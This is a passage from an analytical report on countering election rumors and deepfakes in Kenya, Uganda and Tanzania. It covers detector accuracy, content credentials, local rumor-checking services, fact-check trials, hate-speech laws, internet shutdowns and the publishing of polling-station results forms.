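| Swahili | 28% | 5 of 11 |
| Telugu | 1% | 8 of 11 |

The detectors did badly in English too, so a shortage of training data in other languages can't fully explain their poor results. Ten of the 11 did slightly better, on average, on languages with few public recordings than on all 66 languages. Results also depended on the software that generated the speech, and the Swahili sample came from a single program. A fact-checker in Mombasa can therefore learn very little from a detector's score in English.

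One detector caught 99.6 percent of the fake Swahili recordings, possibly because it labels so much speech as fake. It misclassified about 41 percent of recordings, including genuine ones, in the collections that Borodin and colleagues used to set its threshold. Their Swahili test included no genuine speech, so they could not measure how often the detector mislabels real Swahili recordings as fake.

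Newer test collections fill only some of the gaps. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) contains about 380,000 fake clips made from recordings of volunteers speaking English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. It includes no African or Asian languages. None of the five languages was consistently harder for detectors, but detectors did much worse on clips with an altered face and a genuine voice.

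*IndicDetect* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The detectors often failed when the subject or the AI model changed, or when somebody edited the text to fool them, and Hindi was the most vulnerable to such editing. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) found that further training on South-East Asian speech improved detection of AI-generated speech. Collecting such recordings can therefore fix part of the problem, though new voice generators will keep appearing.

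*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that short training in typical flaws helped people recognize AI-generated faces, and that faces from newer models were not always harder to recognize. Such training is some help to newsrooms, but it cannot reach everyone in family group chats before a vote.

### Marks of origin

A camera or program can mark a file when it creates it, as an alternative to looking for traces afterward. The C2PA standard does this with Content Credentials, a signed record of the file's origin and later edits. Changing the picture without updating the record breaks the signature. Some AI companies also add a watermark, a faint signal spread through the picture or sound that their own software can recognize.

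The signed record is a separate part of the file, and messaging apps often drop it when they compress the file for sending. Taking a screenshot or filming the screen with another phone also creates a new file without the record. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it survives compression better, but heavy editing can destroy it. Someone who runs a free AI model on their own computer may be able to leave the watermark out.

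A picture without a mark may be genuine or fake. Lin and colleagues warn that users who get used to labels may trust unmarked content too readily.

The marks could be more useful to people with real evidence. If whoever filmed the bodies in the Dar es Salaam mortuary had been able to give investigators an original file with a signed time and place, the health ministry would have found it harder to dismiss the video. But hospital staff had their phones searched, and a record of the device, time and place could also have helped the police find the person who filmed it.

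### Una Hakika

The Sentinel Project's service in the Tana Delta relied on local people more than on software. It began in October 2013, after the massacres of 2012-13, under the name Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?" Boyd and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Intake.** Residents reported a rumor by text message, phone call, email or website, anonymously if they wished. Texting the service cost them nothing, and volunteers took reports from people who couldn't read.
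2. **Moderation.** Staff recorded the rumor in a database, noted repeat reports, and gave priority to stories that could lead to violence. They then asked people who were likely to know the facts, such as police officers, local organizations or subscribers nearby, and used more than one source where they could.
3. **Intervention.** Staff sent their findings back to the places that had reported the rumor, usually by the same channel. If a story was especially inflammatory, they might ask elders or religious leaders to address it in person.

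True rumors needed the most care. Staff sometimes waited briefly before confirming a violent incident, to let tempers cool. They also gave context, explaining for example that a reported battle between communities was a fight between individuals. They did not send corrections to villages that had not reported the rumor, because readers there might remember the alarm and miss the denial. This rule may leave out the people who most need a warning, because a village accused in a rumor may be the last to hear about it.

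Over 24 months, Una Hakika carried out 369 investigations, about one every two days. It had 200 trained volunteers and 1,591 subscribers, roughly one in 15 adult mobile phone users in the delta. Residents trusted it enough that when gunmen attacked the Gamba police station in July 2014 and killed 11 people, they told the service several hours before they told the authorities. A national election could produce as many rumors in one night as the service investigated in two years, so a larger version would need many more local checkers.

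Users rated the service highly in a text-message survey in April 2015. The average score was about 8 out of 10. Helping to stop rumors scored 8.53, and the lowest score, 7.43, was for neutrality. But only 27.9 percent of the 968 people contacted replied, and people who liked the service were probably more willing to answer.

Between surveys in January 2014 and September 2015, the share of people in the same 12 villages who knew little about neighboring villages fell by about 25 percentage points. News from neighboring villages and the rest of the county also arrived three or four days sooner. The surveys had no control group of similar villages without the service. Security forces had moved in, other organizations were also working there, and the massacres were further in the past, all of which could have improved relations. Boyd and colleagues caution against treating the changes as proof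 of cause and effect.

Violence between the Orma and the Pokomo fell, but farmers and herders kept fighting. In August 2015, the fighting killed several people at Katsangani, and attackers burned houses and shops there. About a week later, people found six bodies in the bush. People were also killed that summer around Hurara, in the southern corridor. Project staff had identified that corridor as high risk in November 2014, while surveying it for a possible expansion. As around Eldoret in 2007, someone knew where the danger was, but that didn't prevent the killing.

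### Kenya's early-warning project in 2022

An early-warning system collects signs of coming violence and passes them to people who can respond. Before Kenya's 2022 election, two United Nations bodies and the National Cohesion and Integration Commission set out to strengthen the country's system, with a budget of nearly $1.6 million. *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023) describes how it worked. Residents could text reports to the number 108, and researchers surveyed opinion in seven counties thought to be at risk. Code for Africa and other organizations used AI tools to search social media for hate speech and false stories. Staff checked this information and passed it to mediators, police and peace groups.

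In the week before and the week after the vote, people from 25 counties shared reports in a WhatsApp group. They identified 114 incidents and responded to 77, about two-thirds. Kabongah separately reports more than 200 incidents on the project's main platform and says 70 percent were addressed, but the share is given as over 90 percent in the evaluation's summary. Staff produced only four of the eight weekly reports planned for the election period.

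A response could be anything from a security patrol to a peace message, so these counts don't measure how many attacks the project prevented. The online searches found more than 800 cases of harmful content, and staff classed 240 of them as misinformation or disinformation. Much of the rest was presumably hate speech or incitement, which a fact-check can't correct.

Kabongah credits the project with helping to reduce violence, partly because respondents widely linked its work to the peaceful transfer of power. But most of the people he consulted had run the project, worked for it or benefited from it, and the evaluation had no comparison group. Kenya's elections in 2013 and 2022 probably avoided mass ethnic killing for several reasons, including political alliances and, in 2022, results forms posted online that anyone could add up.

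The project also spread peace messages through influencers and 14 local-language radio stations with an estimated 10.4 million listeners. One partner's peace content reached about 759,000 people on social media in July 2022. Roughly 4 percent of them reacted to it, and 1.4 percent did something more active, such as commenting or sharing. These figures don't measure whether anybody became less willing to fight. The project's local work is easier to connect to preventing violence. In two constituencies in Wajir, in the northeast, women whom the project had trained as mediators helped address existing conflicts that could have disrupted the election.

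### What fact-checks change

A correction can change what people believe without changing what they forward. A parent who doubts a warning about an attack may still send it on just in case, and many of the media students questioned by Finlay and colleagues were willing to do the same. Changing what people believe or forward may not prevent violence either, since some people join attacks for loot or land. Researchers have to measure belief, sharing and violence separately, and most trials have measured belief.

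The results on belief are fairly encouraging. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still visible more than two weeks later. But participants saw the fact-checks in a survey, and outside an experiment many people who hear a rumor never see the correction.

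Trials on WhatsApp come closer to real use. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with a trusted civil society organization in Zimbabwe that sent messages about COVID-19 to 27,000 subscribers at randomly chosen times. Among 864 people surveyed, knowledge rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and the estimated share who broke lockdown rules fell by 30 percentage points. The lockdown estimate comes from a survey technique that lets people report breaking the rules without revealing their individual answers, but it is less precise than a direct question, so the true effect could be much smaller.

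*Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in South Africa that encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. Participants learned the content and became better at recognizing new false stories, especially if they received short texts instead of podcasts. This matters on election night, when people may see rumors that nobody has checked yet.

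One-time training seems less reliable. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) gave Indian voters an hour of media literacy teaching at home during the 2019 election. Among the 1,224 participants, the teaching did not significantly improve the ability to identify false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognizing false stories that suited their views.

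A correction from another member of a chat group can reduce belief in a rumor. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, showed about 5,100 Indians examples of such corrections online. The corrections substantially reduced belief in false stories, including stories tied to group identity, and citing a source usually added little. But someone in the group has to be willing to object, which is less likely when every member belongs to the community that the rumor portrays as the victim.

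The best evidence on sharing comes from *Battling the coronavirus infodemic among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024), which tested ways to stop more than 15,000 Facebook Messenger users from passing on false posts about COVID-19. Warning labels and links to related articles had no detectable effect. Asking people to think about accuracy lowered their intention to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, a relative drop of about 5 percent.

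A 5 percent cut in forwarding would hardly slow a fast rumor. Suppose each person who forwards a story causes two others to forward it. In the tenth round, 1,024 people forward it. If the average falls from 2 to 1.9, about 613 people forward it in the tenth round, which is still more than the 512 who forwarded the original rumor in the ninth. The cut delays the rumor by less than one round, perhaps minutes in a busy group.

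### Tests of peace messages

Peace messages try to make people less willing to fight, whatever they believe about a rumor. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a trial in which communities in Rwanda listened for a year to a radio drama about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' own beliefs, but it changed what they thought was socially acceptable and made them more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate. That could matter for rioting, because in Granovetter's model people decide whether to join by watching others. But the trial took place in peacetime and did not measure violence.

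*Votes and Violence* (Collier and Vicente, 2014) measured the effects of a campaign against electoral violence before Nigeria's 2007 elections. The campaign held town meetings, put on street theater and went door to door in randomly chosen places. Compared with places that had no campaign, people there felt less threatened and more of them voted, and journalists' records showed less intense violence. The campaign was mainly directed at politicians' use of intimidation and did not correct rumors, so its success can't show that a fact-check would have had the same effect.

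Nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of whether correcting rumors prevents attacks, and one would be difficult because it could need more districts than a country has. Kenya, for example, has 290 constituencies. If 10 percent of districts would otherwise see violence and a correction service halved that to 5 percent, researchers would need about 430 districts with the service and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

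## What do laws, platform rules and internet shutdowns achieve?

Governments and companies can punish people who spread rumors, cut off the internet or change how messages spread, and an electoral commission can publish its count in enough detail for anyone to check. Nobody has shown that any of these measures prevents attacks. Shutdowns have the worst record because they block evidence and corrections along with rumors. Publishing the results of every polling station does the least damage and lets people check more claims for themselves.

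### Kenya's speech laws

Kenya's constitution protects free expression but not hate speech, incitement to violence or ethnic incitement. Section 62 of the National Cohesion and Integration Act makes it a crime to use words intended to stir up hatred or violence against people because of their ethnicity or race. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission reminded Kenyans in July 2026 that the law applies to online posts as well as rallies, Capital FM reported. The offense doesn't depend on how someone produced the words, so it should also cover a cloned voice.

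On August 3, the commission, the electoral commission, the police, prosecutors and several other agencies announced that they would share intelligence and coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to Capital FM. The electoral commission warned that politicians who used hate speech risked disqualification, as Omelo reports in *Politicians face ballot ban over hate speech ahead of 2027 polls*. That threat probably deters candidates more than a fine that a court might impose years later, but it doesn't deter anonymous makers of voice notes who aren't running for office.

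Penalties on politicians may not last. On July 14, a committee of the electoral commission sanctioned David Gikaria, a member of parliament from Nakuru. The High Court suspended the sanctions the next day, according to Capital FM's *High Court Suspends IEBC Sanctions Against Nakuru Town East MP David Gikaria* (2026). In November, the cohesion commission faulted the governor of Kajiado, Joseph Ole Lenku, for calling rival parties enemies and gave him seven days to respond to its proposed remedies (Capital FM's *Lenku faces NCIC remedial action over remarks on Maasai political representation* (2026)).

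Critics say the authorities use such laws against opponents. Hours before the August announcement, police arrested John Kaguchia, a member of parliament, after a video circulated of him making controversial remarks about supporters of President William Ruto. His lawyer asked why other politicians accused of inflammatory remarks had not faced similar action, and by that evening the police had not publicly explained the arrest. One arrest can't show whether enforcement is selective, but the commission could help settle the question by publishing every complaint it receives, along with the speaker's party and the outcome.

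The evidence against Uganda's government is stronger. The UN human rights office found that the government applied restrictive laws, including the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act, in an "arbitrary and discriminatory" way (Nanfuka, 2026, *Navigating The Aftermath of Uganda's Internet Shutdown*).

Hate speech laws also don't cover some of the most dangerous rumors. A message that armed men are gathering behind the church may contain no insult or call to attack anyone. A law against false information could cover it, but someone would have to decide what is false, and people who forward the warning in good faith could go to prison.

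### Text messages in 2013

Before the March 2013 election, Kenya's government tried to prevent a repeat of the messages of 2007-08. It required people to register their SIM cards so that police could trace senders. Politicians had to submit bulk messages to phone companies for screening, and could send them only in English or Swahili. The cohesion commission also flagged words in Kikuyu, Luo and Kalenjin. People convicted of spreading hatred by text faced up to three years in prison.

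Bowman and Bowman (2016), in *Censorship or self-control?*, studied the text messages Kenyan voters received. Their team interviewed 101 people who had just voted, and about a year later a polling firm questioned at least 2,000 Kenyans. Most of the election messages people remembered urged them to vote or asked whether they had. Few people reported hate messages about an ethnic group, and nobody interviewed in election week reported a message that contained a flagged word or suggested attacking a particular group. They conclude that hate speech by text message declined between 2008 and 2013.

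The decline was probably real, but the survey data can't show how large it was or what caused it. The researchers had no similar survey from 2007-08 for comparison. Some voters refused to show interviewers offensive messages or had already deleted them, and others may have feared getting into trouble. By the time of the poll, many people had probably forgotten what they received. Kenyans also had other reasons to be calmer in 2013, above all the alliance between Uhuru Kenyatta and Ruto.

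It is also unclear how much the screening itself achieved. Ndemo, the information ministry official, said that phone companies were blocking a huge number of hate messages every day. Bowman and Bowman doubt that the companies had the capacity, and suggest that Ndemo may have wanted Kenyans to know the state was watching. Fear of being watched could have deterred people from sending hate messages even if the filter didn't work.

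Some messages easily got around the rules. One voter received a text saying that the electoral commission was "under pressure to rig the election". It contained no threat or flagged word, but after a close count it could have been more dangerous than an insult. In 2007-08, a false text saying that Raila Odinga was in prison had led to rioting, and a filter for hateful words would have let it through.

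Broadcasters and newspapers, urged on by the state and donors, also joined a peace campaign that weakened their reporting. Free Speech Debate's *From incitement to self-censorship* reports that journalists gave too little coverage to an attack that killed 13 people in Mombasa and to armed gangs confiscating identity cards in a Nairobi slum. This made voters less likely to hear about gangs they needed to know about.

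### Two shutdowns

Tanzania cut off the internet on October 29, 2025, as polling stations opened, and gave no explanation, according to Context's *How an internet blackout affected Tanzania's election*. The German site heise online reported that WhatsApp, Signal and Facebook Messenger still didn't work after the connection returned. Uganda's regulator ordered its shutdown on January 13, 2026, citing "online misinformation", electoral fraud and incitement to violence, Human Rights Watch reported. After the Ugandan shutdown ended, the authorities blocked several social media apps, as measurements in OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) confirm. OONI uses volunteers' devices to detect censorship.

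| | Tanzania, 2025 | Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier restrictions | X blocked from May 20 | Starlink satellite service disabled on January 1 |
| Start | October 29, polling day | 6 p.m. on January 13, two days before the vote |
| Official reason | None | Misinformation, fraud and incitement |
| Internet restored | November 3 | Late on January 17 |
| Still restricted afterward | Social media and messaging apps | WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X |

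A week before Uganda's internet shutdown, the country's regulator promised not to block the internet, according to the Internet Society (2026). On January 13, allAfrica reported that the regulator's head, Nyombi Thembo, had dismissed as "fake news" a notice about an indefinite suspension of internet and mobile money services. The shutdown began that evening, so the notice turned out to be mostly right.

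The notice may have been a forgery, since the real order was temporary. But people who believed it and withdrew some cash were better off than people who trusted Thembo, because the shutdown also stopped mobile money withdrawals, according to Nanfuka. So with the vote two days away, Ugandans had less reason to believe the regulator the next time it called something false.

The regulator exempted hospitals, banks and other essential services, but the Internet Society quotes a local contact who said that "a lot of local stuff has broken". Motorcycle taxi riders and market traders lost business, and the two largest internet providers reportedly lost more than $6 million in data revenue. The election also suffered. Uganda had spent about $15 million on voter verification machines, and some of their functions needed the internet. When machines failed, officials checked voters by hand, and Nanfuka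 reports delays.

### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

Hundreds of people died in Tanzania despite the internet shutdown. The government might argue that more would have died if protesters had been able to organize online. We can't tell from one country whether that is true, so researchers have compared many shutdowns, or places that the same shutdown affected differently.

*Pulling through elections by pulling the plug* (Garbe, 2023) compared African elections from 2015 to 2020 and found more violence where the government had disrupted the internet, even after accounting for income, local conflict and type of regime. This doesn't show that disruption causes violence, because a government that expects trouble, or plans to cause it, is more likely to disrupt the internet.

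Garbe then studied Uganda's 2016 election, when the authorities blocked social media on polling day. She combined observers' reports from 195 polling stations with a survey of who had internet access and whom they supported. In places with strong opposition support, the estimated chance that observers would record violence against voters was 10 percent where many people had been online before the block, and 2 percent where few had. Garbe suggests that the authorities could have used the internet to find their opponents, then turned it off to hide the violence against them.

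The block covered the whole country, so she couldn't compare places with and without it, and well-connected opposition areas might have seen more violence even without it. Internet access and opposition support together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in violence. The violence she studied was mostly intimidation by the state and its allies, so her study offers little evidence about neighbors acting on a rumor.

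Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, used daily records of protests and riots in African countries that disrupted communications between 2017 and mid-2019. They found that shutdowns had no strong, clear effect on unrest in either direction. Protests and riots that had begun before a shutdown generally continued at the same rate or became more frequent. In December 2017, Ethiopia blocked social media during ethnic tensions, mainly in the Amhara and Oromia regions, and ethnic clashes surged in the first few days. Rydzak had earlier found that riots in India also became more frequent after local shutdowns, compared with unrest when the authorities left the internet on.

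One possible reason is that a shutdown disorganizes a crowd without dispersing it. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a conference paper on India, notes that less organized protests are more likely to become violent. In Granovetter's terms, a shutdown stops people from hearing that others have joined a riot, but also from hearing that most of their neighbors have stayed home.

The strongest case for a shutdown would be for a short, local one in the hours between a false report of an attack and the revenge for it. But a rumor that has already reached the market can spread without the internet. Internet restrictions did not stop the revenge attacks in Manipur in May 2023. The video from B Phainom came out 11 weeks later, while mobile internet was still off, and police made their first arrest within a day of its release. If people had seen the video in May, it might have provoked revenge, but it might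 also have forced the police to act while the attacks were still going on.

An internet shutdown blocks corrections that travel on the same networks as rumors. Fact-checkers can't receive suspicious clips from WhatsApp groups or send back their findings. A service like Una Hakika might keep working because it relied largely on calls and text messages. A leader falsely rumored to be dead can still go on the radio to show that he is alive, if the government lets him.

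### What the platforms do

In 2018, false messages about child kidnappers led mobs in India to murder strangers, and WhatsApp responded by limiting users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019. Since April 2020, users can forward a message marked "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp said that the number of such messages then fell by 70 percent, but this doesn't show how many people copied the text or re-recorded the story in their own voice.

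*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed messages considerably but did not stop highly viral ones. A delay of some hours could be very useful if someone is checking the rumor. But the limits hardly affect a local rumor, because a WhatsApp group can have 1,024 members. Someone who sends a new voice note to five full groups can reach about 5,000 people before anybody forwards it.

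Meta, TikTok and YouTube also require users to disclose realistic AI content, and they can add a label themselves if a file carries a marker of its origin. The rule works mainly for people willing to follow it, and many who made AI videos for Bangladesh's 2026 campaign ignored it.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act obliges people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them, but the rule doesn't protect voters in Kenya or Uganda. In February 2026, India ordered platforms to label synthetic content and to take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order. That is fast enough to matter during a riot, but it gives platforms very little time to question an order from a government that wants to hide something.

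Neither labels nor forwarding limits help if moderators can't understand the posts. A lawsuit in Nairobi may decide whether a company must pay for such failures. In late 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the Amhara region, and revealed where he lived. On November 3, gunmen shot him dead outside his home. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts, and that Facebook told him it had removed one of them eight days after the killing. In December 2022, he and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher, sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated Facebook for much of Africa. They want Meta to hire more moderators and create a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

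Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was liable. To win, the family may have to show that the posts contributed to the murder, and gunmen in a civil war could have found a well-known professor without Facebook. Still, few cases connect online posts to an ethnic killing so directly, and the posts did not require AI. A judgment against Meta would make it expensive to operate in a language its moderators can't read. The company could respond by hiring moderators who can, or by using software that deletes more posts, including evidence of abuses.

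### Publishing the count

At each of Kenya's 46,229 polling stations in 2022, officials counted the ballots, and party agents could sign the results form and take a copy. Officials then sent a photograph of the form to the electoral commission, which posted it on a public website. Voters could look up their own polling station and compare the photograph with the form on its door, whereas in 2007 they had to wait for a total that even the official review could not reconstruct.

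This makes it much harder to invent a national result. Ruto beat Odinga by 233,211 votes, so a forger trying to show that Odinga had won would have had to move at least 116,606 votes from Ruto to Odinga. The law allowed no more than 700 voters at a polling station. Even if every voter at each station had turned out for Ruto, the forger would have needed to falsify 167 forms, and a realistic forgery would take many more. AI could easily generate images of the forms, but it couldn't change the copies of the originals that local agents held.

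Publishing the forms online didn't stop false claims. Newsrooms added up the forms in different orders, so for days they showed different candidates in the lead. Four of the seven commissioners rejected the result partly because the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01, which they said represented about 142,000 extra votes. In fact, 0.01 percent of the vote was about 1,400 votes, and the discrepancy came from rounding. The mistake was easy to check, but the commissioners' objection still gave Odinga's supporters a reason to reject the result. Odinga's side also alleged that hackers had altered the forms online. The Supreme Court had officials compare the originals with the images, and they found no significant differences.

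A published form shows what officials wrote, but it doesn't show whether somebody stuffed the ballot box, bribed voters or chased them away. It also doesn't help people judge a rumor that a village is under attack. Nor does it protect officials. Daniel Musyoka, who managed the count in a Nairobi constituency, disappeared from his tallying center, and his body was later found far from the city.

The system also needs a working internet connection. In 2016, Uganda's main opposition party planned to have teams photograph the results forms and send them to headquarters by WhatsApp. Garbe reports that the government's block stopped them, and that collecting even some of the forms on paper took more than two weeks. The deadline for challenging the result in court was ten days. The photographs would also have helped the government refute any false claim of an opposition victory.

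A promise to publish results can create suspicion if it is broken. Nigeria's electoral commission had said it would upload results from each polling unit during the 2023 election, but the system failed to show the presidential results on polling day. This gave people who had expected to check the count a reason to think somebody was hiding it.

In August 2026, Kenya's electoral commission suspended its purchases of ballot papers and technology for the 2027 election while a review board considered a complaint (Capital FM, *IEBC freezes ballot paper, technology tenders after review*, 2026). A month earlier, one of its commissioners had warned that continued attacks on the commission could lead people to reject the result (Capital FM, *Sustained Attacks on IEBC Could Fuel Rejection of 2027 Election Results*, 2026). The commission can't prevent those attacks, but it can test the results website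 in public well before the vote.

### Can governments judge what is false?

Some scholars think critics too readily treat every African shutdown as simple repression. In *It's Time to Revisit the Framing of Internet Shutdowns in Africa* (2022), Gagliardone and Stremlau call for other ways of looking at shutdowns. Stremlau and Dobson describe a widening conflict between rival ideas of how the internet should work, in which governments cite false information, fair elections and national security as reasons for shutdowns, while human rights groups and platforms see them as censorship.

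Governments have a serious argument for intervening rather than leaving the response to platforms. When a false report of a massacre is spreading, somebody has to act within hours. The police may know that no massacre took place, and they are responsible for protecting the people a mob would kill if it believed the report. A company in California has no such duty and may have nobody on shift who reads the language. Voters can also at least try to remove a government, which they cannot do with Facebook's management.

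But governments have made false judgments about the claims that matter most. Tanzania's health ministry called the mortuary video inauthentic, and Uganda's regulator dismissed reports of a shutdown that then took place. After the Democratic Republic of the Congo voted in December 2018, the authorities restricted the internet to stop "fake results" from circulating, according to Quartz's *Why do African governments shut down the internet*. The Catholic Church, which had sent some 40,000 observers, then said the official result didn't match its own data. If the Church was right, the government was restricting the internet to protect a false result.

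Governments are most likely to be wrong, or to lie, about their own conduct. A district police chief has little reason to lie about whether a church is on fire, and can send an officer to film it, but an interior minister has a strong reason to lie about who shot protesters, as does a president about who won an election. It would therefore be reasonable to let officials broadcast a denial of any rumor, with their evidence, but not to let them punish people for sharing claims about vote counts or police killings. Uganda took the opposite approach in January 2026, when its regulator said that only the electoral commission could declare results and that sharing unverified ones was illegal.

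Courts can check some of these powers where judges are independent. Kenya's High Court suspended the decision against Gikaria within a day, and Rydzak and colleagues note that Zimbabwe's high court declared a shutdown there illegal. A ruling made after the internet is back on comes too late for people who needed to send evidence or receive warnings during the shutdown, so judges would need to hear such cases before an election, while the government is still promising not to shut the internet down.
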